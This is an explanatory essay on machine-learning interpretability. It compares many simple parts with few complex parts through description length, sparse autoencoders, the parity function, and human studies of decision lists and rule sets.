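# Many simple parts or few complex parts: two routes to understandable models

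## What counts as a part, and what counts as simple

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Some models need little explaining, such as a list of ten lending rules that a clerk can read and apply by hand. Neural networks are harder to explain because nobody writes down their rules. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights until the outputs are good. Anyone with access can read the weights, but they will learn almost nothing from them about why the network behaves as it does.

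Researchers break a network into parts and describe those. A part here is any unit of an explanation that has its own description, such as a rule, a curve, a neuron, or a piece of a weight matrix. Choosing the parts is difficult. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the obvious candidates, like single neurons or whole layers, don't always correspond to one interpretable computation.

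One way to explain a model is to divide it into many parts that are each easy to understand. Another is to look for a few more complex parts that make the whole explanation short. Which approach gives more understanding is partly a safety question, because developers hope to use such explanations to find misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that pursues aims they did not intend.

### Five quantities

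People call an explanation simple for at least five different reasons, and an explanation can do well on one count and badly on another.

- **Parts available:** everything the explanation contains, whether or not a given input calls for it.
- **Active parts:** the parts in use on one input.
- **Part complexity:** how much one has to say to describe a single part, for example the number of conditions in a rule.
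- **Connections:** which part feeds which, and in what order.
- **Total description length:** the number of bits it takes to state all the parts, how they connect, and which are in use.

A telephone directory is an extreme case of many simple parts. It may have a million parts, but each fits on a line, a caller needs one at a time, and the only connection between them is alphabetical order. But the whole directory is very long, and nobody would claim to have all of it in mind.

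### The whole model, or one piece at a time

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, this means they can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is decomposable when every question is as easy to understand as "is the patient's diastolic blood pressure over 150?"

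Lipton also noted that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed to make one prediction. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 yes-or-no questions, but a reader follows only ten of them to get one prediction. Whether that tree is small depends on whether one counts all the available parts or only those active in a given prediction. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, since a long enough rule list can be more opaque than a compact neural network.

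Decomposability also has a weakness, because a part's meaning may depend on the other parts. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. Someone who reads that weight alone may draw the wrong conclusion, even though the weight seems clear.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the two terms, classing shallow decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead treats every simulatable model as decomposable too, which implies that a reader who can hold the whole model in mind also understands its parts. That seems too strong, because a person can work out a formula's output mechanically without knowing what a coefficient stands for. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability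 to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) kept the two properties separate in a survey. Some questions asked people for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval.

### Some vocabulary

**Activations and superposition.** When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that is meant to stand for one concept. Neurons, the individual numbers in the list, often don't carry one feature each, though that would be convenient. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed why, using small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times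 out of ten, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because the directions are no longer at right angles and one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. Interference stays low as long as features rarely occur together.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The idea comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most entries in the long list are zero. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) applies it to networks. If features combine linearly into activations, sparse coding can recover them, though in no particular order. An SAE's dictionary size is the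 number of available parts, and the number active on one input is called L0. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly that networks store many of their working variables as directions. The critical essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies this hypothesis as one of two theories behind this line of research.

A **circuit** is the subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, trace the circuits a small language model uses to choose a gendered possessive pronoun and to close a bracket.

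*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced **decision lists**, which are ordered chains of if-then-else rules in which the first matching rule determines the output, with a default at the end. They suit a general pattern with exceptions: if it is a penguin, it does not fly; otherwise, if it is a bird, it flies; otherwise, it does not. Rivest remarked that a decision list has a simpler structure than a decision tree but allows a more complex decision at each step, so the original paper already contained the trade-off between simpler connections and simpler parts.

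An additive model sums separate functions, each of one input or a pair of inputs. A risk score might add a curve for age to a curve for blood pressure, and a reader can look at each curve separately. For this reason, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the generalized additive model as an example of a mostly decomposable model. To give a yes-or-no answer, an additive model compares the sum with a threshold.

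### Four-bit parity

The four-bit parity function takes four inputs, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Written as a decision list, the parity of four inputs takes eight rules. Eight of the 16 possible input combinations have an odd number of 1s, and each needs its own rule, such as "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 and x4 = 0, output 1". The default output is 0. Every rule needs all four conditions, for a total of 32, because changing any single input changes the answer. A rule that ignored x4, for example, would be wrong half the time. In general, as Rivest notes, parity of *k* inputs converts into 2^(*k*−1) rules of *k* conditions each.

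Eight rules of four conditions each is the natural way to write the list, though it doesn't use the fewest conditions. Suppose the list starts with the four rules for odd inputs in which x1 = 1. A rule with one condition, "if x1 = 1, output 0", then covers the remaining cases with x1 = 1, and later rules need not mention x1. Continuing this way gives ten rules and 28 conditions, rather than 32. Few readers would find this version easier to follow, because its rules depend on earlier ones. The short rule, for example, means "x1 = 1 and none of the four rules above matched".

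The alternative is a chain of XOR gates. An XOR gate takes two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first gate takes x1 and x2, the second takes the first gate's output and x3, and the third takes the second gate's output and x4. The third gate outputs the parity.

| | Eight-rule list | XOR chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parts available | 8 rules and a default | 3 gates |
| Active parts on one input | 1 | 3 |
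| Part complexity | 4 conditions | one two-input operation |
| Connections | none that matter, since no input matches two rules | each gate feeds the next |
| Total length | 32 conditions | 3 gates for a reader who knows XOR; 12 conditions for one who does not |

The 12 in the last row comes from writing out each gate as two rules of two conditions. Most of the saving over 32 therefore comes from letting one part use another part's result, which the flat list doesn't allow, rather than from treating XOR as a single part. The gap widens quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs, the flat list needs 512 rules of ten conditions each, while the chain needs nine gates.

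The list does have one advantage, which is that a single rule explains why the input 0100 produced a 1. With the chain, the reader has to work through all three gates.

An additive model that compares a sum of one-input functions with a threshold cannot express the parity of four inputs. Flipping x2 changes the correct answer but not the value of the function that depends on x1. Since flipping x2 pairs each of the eight odd input combinations with one of the eight even ones, this function contributes the same total over both groups. The same is true of every other function in the sum, because each ignores at least one input. The eight odd scores therefore have the same total as the eight even scores. A correct model would need every odd score above the threshold and every even score at or below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal. Functions of two or three inputs fail for the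 same reason. The perceptron, an early neural network, had this limit, as Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) recount in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*.

But the difficulty disappears if we change one building block so that it checks whether the sum of the four inputs is odd, instead of comparing the sum with a threshold. The whole function is then a single short part for a reader who can count and knows what "odd" means.

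Carcassi and Szymanik show the same dependence systematically. They wrote out the shortest formula for every category that two yes-or-no properties can define, in three logical languages with different operators. "Exactly one of *p* and *q*" takes five nested operators in a language that has only NAND ("not both"), three in a language with "not", "and", "or" and "nor", and one in a language that includes XOR. The third language has no "and", so "*p* and *q*" takes four operators there but only one in the second language. Which of the two concepts is simpler therefore depends on the language. Four properties can define 65,536 categories, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) report in *Cognitive Thermometers* that all of them can be written in at most eight symbols if nine operators are available. With NAND alone some need 16, and with only "or" and "not" some need 35.

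There is some evidence that people find parity easier than a formal measure would suggest. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) compares its own difficulty ranking with experiments that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. The formal ranking rates XORs of two and three variables as the most difficult, but the human subjects found them easier than some other formulas. The paper's explanation is that working with a concept may differ from learning its value. People may also have a built-in operator like "these two differ". Behaviour alone will rarely show which operators people have. In simulations that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe, learning data revealed the true set of operators in well under one percent of experiments.

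Outside logic puzzles, the building blocks come from training and experience. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and suggest that a reader's chunks depend on their expertise. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental diseases, while a layperson sees two unrelated entries. They also expect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer both ideas as hypotheses to test.

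### Why the two positions can disagree

The case for simple parts is that a neural network is too large to understand all at once. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network to a compiled computer program whose source code is missing. Nobody can understand such a program by trying every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. Reverse engineers instead divide the program's memory into variables that they can think about separately. Olah argues that a network's activations need to be divided in the same way, and warns against expecting a short explanation, since the job should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program. Elhage and colleagues argue that decomposability lets people reason about a model without fitting all of it in their heads.

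Those who care about total length start from the whole model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and likens it to the model's description length. On this view, a thousand transparent parts are of little use if nobody can say what they do together. The paper also calls its notion of interpretability independent of domain knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the parity example, where the length of the description depends on whether the reader knows the word "odd".

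The positions are closer than they first appear, because Olah's argument also relies on length. Code helps a reverse engineer because it gives a non-exponential description of what the program does. The flat parity list is exponentially long, even though each rule is easy to read. The XOR chain avoids that length and still has small parts. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise ask for components that are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible in use on any input.

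Disagreement arises when these aims conflict, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of when that happens. It divides the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe the wiring, to describe each part, and to connect the parts to concepts the reader already has. Cutting a part into smaller ones shortens the description of each piece but adds wiring, and past some point the added wiring takes more length to describe than the cut saves. Even a cut that shortens the description of the model can make it harder to understand if the new parts match nothing the reader knows. Gauderis and colleagues expect compression and human understanding to go together in most cases, because they conjecture that the regularities a capable model exploits are mostly ones people can understand. They also acknowledge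 that research has succeeded mostly in shortening the descriptions of parts and wiring, and has explored much less how to connect the parts to the reader's concepts.

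## What description length measures, and what it leaves out

Total description length is the only one of the five quantities that takes the other four into account. It is based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Grünwald and Roos (2019) describe in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* as a theory of inductive inference, meaning a way of learning from data. Interpretability researchers instead use MDL to choose explanations that people can understand.

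### Two-part codes

MDL starts from the observation that any regularity in data can shorten its description. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence itself, because the tosses have no such pattern.

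A code turns data into bits, and a good code gives its shortest codewords to the most common items. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, Galbrun (2020) encodes a sequence of 14 letters drawn from a five-letter alphabet. With codewords of equal length, each letter needs three bits and the sequence takes 42. If the three most common letters get two-bit codewords and the other two letters get three-bit codewords, the sequence takes 31 bits. The ideal codeword for an item with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits, so an item that appears half the time needs one bit and an item that appears once in a thousand times needs about ten.

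Nobody can read the 31 bits without the table of codewords, so the sender has to transmit the table as well. The result is a two-part code, with total length

L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits used to describe the hypothesis H, here the table. L(D|H) is the number of bits used to describe the data D with the help of H. The MDL principle is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of the two.

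Grünwald applies this to fitting a curve through scattered points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 points and each polynomial coefficient takes 20 bits to record. A straight line has two coefficients but misses most points by a wide margin. If recording its errors takes eight bits a point, the total is 840 bits. A cubic has four coefficients and smaller errors, say five bits a point, for a total of 580 bits. A polynomial of degree 99 can pass through every point, but its 100 coefficients take 2,000 bits. MDL selects the cubic because its total is the smallest of the three.

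### The price of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers were using code length to choose dictionaries before SAEs became popular. In *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) counted the bits needed to encode a dictionary of image patterns, the coefficients used to combine them, and the remaining errors. They trained a large dictionary on a collection of photographs and then removed every entry that made the average code longer, after which 250 entries remained.

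*Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of preliminary notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, contains an early version of this idea for network features. The team suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations, counting the bits for both the codes and the dictionary. They tested this on artificial data with a known number of features, and the best trade-off between bits and error came when the dictionary had exactly that number.

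In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) built a framework for SAEs around description length. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend, within an agreed margin of error. For each input, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the dictionary once, so that the friend can turn the features back into activations.

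The cost per input follows from two steps. Picking out one feature from a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, since each bit halves the number of candidates. Stating how strongly that feature is active takes another B bits, where B depends on how coarsely the sender rounds. With L0 active features, the description length is therefore at most

DL ≤ L0 (B + log₂ D).

This is an upper bound because it includes bits for the order of the features, which the friend doesn't need. It also uses the same number of bits for common and rare features.

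Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer of GPT-2 produces 768 activations. They compare three ways of sending these activations, with B = 7 in all three.

| Method | Parts available | Active parts | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
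| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible input | 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 | 13,993 as printed; 2,006 by the bound |

The third method takes sparsity to its limit, with one dictionary entry for every possible input sequence. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so the dictionary needs 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Identifying one of them takes 1,999 bits. The bound adds seven bits for the entry's strength, for a total of 2,006, but the printed figure of 13,993 is 1,999 multiplied by seven. With the correction, the ordinary SAE still has the shortest code, but this method's code is only about 1.4 times as long, rather than ten times, and is shorter than the code for the raw activations.

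A bigger problem with the comparison is that the SAE loses information. It recovers 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods recover all of it. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair. Galbrun is stricter, arguing in a survey that comparing lengths is meaningless unless one can separate savings due to structure from savings due to distortion. The usual remedy is to count the corrections needed to restore the lost information as part of the description.

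If the missing 7% of the variance is spread evenly over the 768 numbers, the errors are about a quarter as large as the original values. At the same rounding, each correction then takes about two bits fewer than the number it corrects, or a little over five bits instead of seven. All 768 corrections would take about 3,900 bits, bringing the SAE's total to about 5,300, barely less than sending the raw activations. On this rough estimate, most of the SAE's saving comes from the information it discards. That information may well be unimportant, but showing this would require another method.

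All these figures also concern activations only. They put no price on the weights that produce the activations, which a later section takes up.

### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues showed the trade-off in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes on the images and kept those that reached the same reconstruction error. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as that error allowed, to about five bits each, and calculated each SAE's code length from how often its features took each value.

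Narrow SAEs with many active features had long codes because the strength of each active feature had to be encoded. Their features looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with few active features also had long codes, because identifying a feature takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

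The stroke features are the framework's best evidence that short codes and understandable parts go together. Most people would choose strokes if asked to explain how to draw a 7. But the researchers relied on their own impressions of sample features and did not test whether the strokes helped a reader predict or explain something. The data were also images, where a person can see at once whether a feature makes sense. Features of a language model are harder to judge this way.

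### When splitting a feature pays

The same accounting gives a rule for feature splitting, which researchers observe in real SAEs. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are recipes. An SAE can keep one feature for each property, or it can split them into three features that never occur together: "French recipe", "French but not a recipe", and "recipe but not French".

A feature that is either present or absent costs on average

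H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per text, where *p* is how often it is present. For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits, so the two original features cost 0.938 bits together.

If the properties are independent, 1% of texts are French recipes, and 9% fall into each of the other two groups. The three split features then require 0.081 + 0.436 + 0.436, or about 0.954 bits. Suppose instead that French texts in the collection are mostly recipes, so that 8% of texts have both properties. Each of the other groups shrinks to 2%, and the three features need 0.402 + 0.141 + 0.141, or about 0.685 bits.

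| | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present in 1% of texts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Both present in 8% of texts | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, since a French recipe activates one feature instead of two. An SAE trained only for sparsity would therefore always split. But splitting shortens the code only when the combination is common enough, which at these frequencies means more than about 2.5% of texts, or two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

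In the 8% case, the sender can also keep the two original features and let the code for "recipe" depend on whether the text is French. This takes about 0.680 bits, slightly less than splitting the features. The earlier code for the two unsplit features was long because it ignored the connection between them, so its length doesn't show that they were the wrong parts. As with the parity function, either better parts or better use of the connections between them can shorten a description.

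### Independent additivity

Besides a short code, Ayonrinde and colleagues require what they call independent additivity, meaning that explaining several features together should amount to explaining each one separately and adding up the results. In their example, a ball is big, blue and bouncy, and anyone who understands the three adjectives understands the description. Without this property, a reader would have to study combinations of features, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs.

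The GPT-2 figures show why code length doesn't guarantee this. Naming one of the possible inputs takes 1,999 bits, enough to send 128 tokens of text at 15.6 bits each. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can run that text through the network and recover the activations at all 128 positions exactly. This method uses 15.6 bits per token, about a ninetieth of what the SAE uses. The copy of GPT-2, like the SAE's dictionary, only has to be sent once. By description length alone, the method is far better than any SAE, but it uses the network itself as the explanation. Independent additivity rules it out, because each token's contribution to the activations depends on all the tokens before it.

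The requirement also rules out some short codes that a reader might like. It generally excludes a code for "recipe" that depends on "French", for example. Ayonrinde and colleagues make an exception for trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. If "bird" sits below "animal", the sender mentions birds only when there is an animal. When 10% of inputs involve an animal and 4% a bird, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.570 bits, and the tree takes 0.566. L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.14, because a bird now activates two features. The tree always has the shorter code, though here the saving is tiny. It probably appeals to readers more because people already think of birds as animals than because its code is shorter.

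It is also unclear how much the requirement guarantees. An ordinary SAE meets it arithmetically, since the reconstruction is a sum of one vector per active feature, but the features' meanings don't have to add up the same way. Lipton's flu model was a sum too, yet nobody could interpret its vaccination weight without knowing which other inputs the model had. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe raw activations as too entangled to interpret, but later count them as satisfying independent additivity, because a list of 768 numbers is also a sum of 768 separate contributions. The arithmetic requirement is easy to check, but parts that nobody understands can meet it. Readers need the meanings to add up as well, and no formula tests for that.

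### The cost of learning the dictionary

The sender transmits the dictionary once and the codes for every token, so the dictionary's share of the total shrinks as the dataset grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore leave the dictionary out of their comparison. At seven bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 directions with 768 numbers each takes 134 million bits, about as much as the codes for 96,000 tokens. For a dataset of a billion tokens, the dictionary is roughly 0.01% of the total.

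But a human reader will never look at a billion tokens. For someone who wants to understand the network's activations on 1,000 tokens, the codes take 1.4 million bits and the dictionary accounts for 99% of the total. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a review of research on perception and language, puts human reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. At that rate, reading the dictionary would take five to eight weeks without a break. In practice, people learn a feature from a short label and some examples of text that activates it, rather than from its 768 numbers. Even at one minute per feature, 25,000 features would take more than 400 hours.

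Adding features to the dictionary raises the bound very little. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit for each active feature, so the bound is lower overall once the number of active features falls from 65 to 62. The reader would have three fewer features to consider on each input but 25,000 more to learn. This may not matter to someone who wants to explain a single output, since they can look up the active features and ignore the rest, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know everything the network might represent.

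MDL doesn't require leaving the dictionary out of the description length. Ramírez and Sapiro included it, as did the Anthropic team. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026) adds a penalty for each dictionary entry based on its strongest use anywhere in the dataset, so entries that help only weakly or occasionally tend to drop out. The penalty is meant to save storage. A similar one could represent a reader's effort, but someone would first have to measure how much effort each additional feature requires.

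### The choice of language

The first section showed that the length of a logical formula depends on the available operators. This problem has a mathematical answer when the data are long enough. Grünwald explains that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data are, because one can always put a translator in front of the program. In theory, one can ignore this constant. But a reader who doesn't know the language has to learn it, so for them the constant has the same drawback as the dictionary.

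With limited data, the choice of language matters even in theory. Grünwald warns that the description of a hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which makes the simple two-part method somewhat arbitrary. *Refined* MDL partly remedies this by using a single code for a whole family of hypotheses and measuring how many different patterns the family could fit. It can distinguish the complexity of families that have the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes two formulas relating a light's intensity to its perceived brightness, each with two adjustable numbers. When researchers generated small samples from one formula, the other fitted them better in 67% of trials, because it was flexible enough to fit noise.

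Refined MDL is of limited use for explanation because its code no longer specifies a particular hypothesis. Galbrun notes that researchers who look for patterns in data mostly keep the cruder two-part code for this reason, since they want to see the patterns as well as know how far the data can be compressed. They then have to decide how many bits to assign to each kind of pattern, which exposes them to the charge of biasing the result. Galbrun concludes that raw bit counts from different encodings usually can't be compared, and that finding interesting and interpretable patterns is what ultimately matters.

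Even in a fixed language, a shorter text can be harder to read. A well-compressed file contains everything the original does in fewer bits, but it looks like random noise, because any pattern a reader could spot would be a regularity the program had failed to exploit. Code length also doesn't include the labels people give to SAE features. Replacing every label with an arbitrary number would leave the length unchanged but make the explanation useless to a person.

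Ayonrinde and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that their measure covers the mathematical description of a network and that putting the features into words is a further step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out a framework of explanatory virtues, likewise measures conciseness by the number of bits in an SAE's code. Within those limits, description length is useful for ranking explanations that use the same language and are equally accurate, as *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does with multidimensional features, discussed in a later section. It also shows the flaw in minimizing L0 alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues go further and propose description length as a less subjective way to evaluate interpretability. That would require evidence that readers find the shorter descriptions easier to understand, which can't be calculated from code lengths.

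### Do people find shorter descriptions easier?

Psychologists have some evidence that rules with shorter descriptions are easier to learn, at least on a small scale. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas that differed in up to four yes-or-no properties, such as the shape or shading of the nucleus. Participants studied which amoebas belonged to a species and then classified them from memory. Across 41 types of rule, accuracy fell as the length of the shortest formula that could express the rule using "and", "or" and "not" increased. Formula length and one other factor, whether the smaller or larger group counted as the species, explained about half the variance in performance. Feldman attributed the rest to unknown strategies and processing factors.

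Memory for sequences follows a similar pattern. In five experiments reported in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, participants tried to notice when a familiar sequence of sounds or images changed. The length of the shortest description in a proposed mental language predicted their performance, and it improved on a model that used only how often one item followed another. *The language of geometry* reports that adults remembering sequences of positions also made more errors when the shortest description was longer. The researchers had to use a language with fewer instructions to get similar results for young children and for participants from the Munduruku, an indigenous group in Brazil. The shortest description for one group may therefore not be the shortest for another.

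Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, tried to infer the language from learning data. They taught people more than 100 concepts and compared how well different sets of operators accounted for the mistakes. A large, somewhat redundant set that included words like "all" and "some" fitted best, while minimal sets like NAND alone did poorly. The simulations that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe give reason for caution about the exact set. But the broader finding is plausible, and it means that the set of operators a logician would find most economical is a poor guide to what people find simple.

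None of these experiments tested anything close to the size of an SAE. Feldman's largest concepts covered 16 possible amoebas, and participants studied each concept for at most 20 seconds. They also knew what every property meant before they started, whereas someone faced with 25,000 features first has to learn what they mean.

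## Experiments with readers of rule lists

Rule-based models are small enough for controlled tests of what makes a model hard to read. Researchers can add a line, a condition or a new concept and time how long people take to use the changed model. Readers in these experiments had the whole model in front of them, unlike Feldman's participants, who had to classify amoebas from memory.

### Why a short rule may not be a simple part

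Rivest defines a *k*-decision list as a decision list in which each rule has at most *k* conditions, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. This limits the complexity of each rule but not the number of rules. The limit can exclude some functions. For example, no 3-decision list of any length can compute the parity of four inputs, because its first rule would fix the output without testing all four, and changing any one input changes the parity.

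Even a low cap allows a lot, because the order of the rules does some of the work of conditions. Here is an invented 1-decision list for loan applications:

1. If the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if they earn over $80,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if their debts exceed half their income, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if they have been a customer for ten years, approve.
5. Otherwise, if they own a home, approve.

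The default is to refuse. Rule five applies only to homeowners who missed no payments, earn $80,000 or less, have debts of at most half their income, and have been customers for less than ten years. Someone who reads only that rule might think that the bank lends to all homeowners. Written out in full, rule five has five conditions instead of one, and the five rules together have 15. Readers therefore can't understand a short rule in a list without reading the rules before it.

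Rivest's procedure for learning a list from examples shows how much a rule's accuracy can depend on its place in the list. The procedure looks for a rule whose matching examples all have the same label, adds the rule to the list, deletes those examples, and repeats. It checks rule five only against the examples left over from the first four rules, so a fifth rule about homeowners can fit all of those examples even if it is wrong about most homeowners.

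The rules in a decision set have no order, so each one has to be accurate by itself. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, developed a way to learn sets with few, short rules that seldom match the same case. They print a set and a list learned from the same medical records. The set has seven rules with 18 conditions, and the list has six rules with ten. But a later rule in the list applies only when the earlier ones don't, and spelling out every rule in full takes 40 conditions. The set's rules are therefore simpler when everything a rule depends on is counted, even though the list is shorter.

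The rules in a set also depend partly on one another. In the printed example, a 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high enough body mass index matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. As a tie-break, the model uses the rule that did better on the training data. Cases that match no rule get a default prediction. Across the three datasets Lakkaraju and colleagues used, the tie-break or the default decided 14% to 22% of cases.

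### Sets against lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the two forms on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a rule set or a rule list for diagnosing diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. In two other questions, they described in writing all the patients with a given disease.

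| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The most common mistakes with the list included forgetting that a rule applies only when no earlier rule has applied. These students knew how if-then-else statements work, so they probably understood the principle but lost track of it while writing. The figures for time and words are less certain than the accuracy figures. If half the students saw the list, they wrote about 47 descriptions, and only about eight were correct.

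The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because different algorithms produced the two models and their content differed. The set had 12 rules and covered all six diseases, while the list had 11 and left out two rare blood cancers. A cleaner test would use the same model, written in both forms.

The questions also favoured rule sets. A reader of a list who wants to describe everyone with depression has to combine each depression rule with the failure of all the rules above it. Diagnosing one patient whose details are all known is easier, because the reader can start at the top and stop at the first match, but none of the questions tested this. The results are good evidence that self-contained rules help people describe a model's general behaviour, but they provide little evidence about explaining a single output.

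### What each kind of complexity costs

Two larger studies measured several kinds of complexity separately, using decision sets that the researchers wrote by hand. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine learning system had worked out the food preferences or medical treatments of various aliens. Using aliens kept people from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine. Each question gave a decision set, a recommendation and some facts about an alien, and the participant judged whether the recommendation agreed with the rules.

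The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an extended version that the same group ran next. It added two tasks, in which participants worked out a recommendation themselves or judged whether changing one fact would change the answer. The group recruited 900 people for this version and analysed the answers of 367.

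The table gives the estimated extra seconds per question, for participants who answered correctly.

| Change to the decision set | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
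| Naming concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

A "concept" here is a combination of facts that recurs in the rules, such as "coughing or checking the news". Adding concepts and naming them each had statistically significant effects in all four columns. The effects of lines and terms were less consistent. For 2019, Lage and colleagues write that both were significant only for recipes, but the p-values in their table indicate that both were significant only for medicine.

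An extra line and an extra term are misleading units for comparing the two studies, because the extra term is added to every line in the set. In these units, the studies seem to disagree about which slows readers more. In the 2019 study the sets had two, five or ten lines, so one more term per line meant almost six more terms on average, and each added about a third of a second. One more line brought three or four output terms, besides its conditions, and added about a second. By this rough calculation, a given amount of text slowed readers about equally whether it was in new lines or added to existing ones. A similar calculation for the 2018 study indicates that text in new lines slowed readers about four times as much as text added to existing ones. Neither study suggests that readers benefit from breaking the same content into more lines.

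Readers took five to eight seconds longer for each additional concept, but only one to four seconds longer for each additional line. The difference is partly due to how the researchers designed the questions. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, but they could skip most lines once they saw that the conditions didn't match. Extra concepts therefore added to the active parts, while extra lines mainly added to the parts available. For someone answering one question, unused parts added only a little time.

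None of these changes significantly affected accuracy in 2019. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions took longer instead of producing more errors. Participants also rated the more complex sets as harder to use. Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they work faster, so those ratings may partly reflect how long the questions took.

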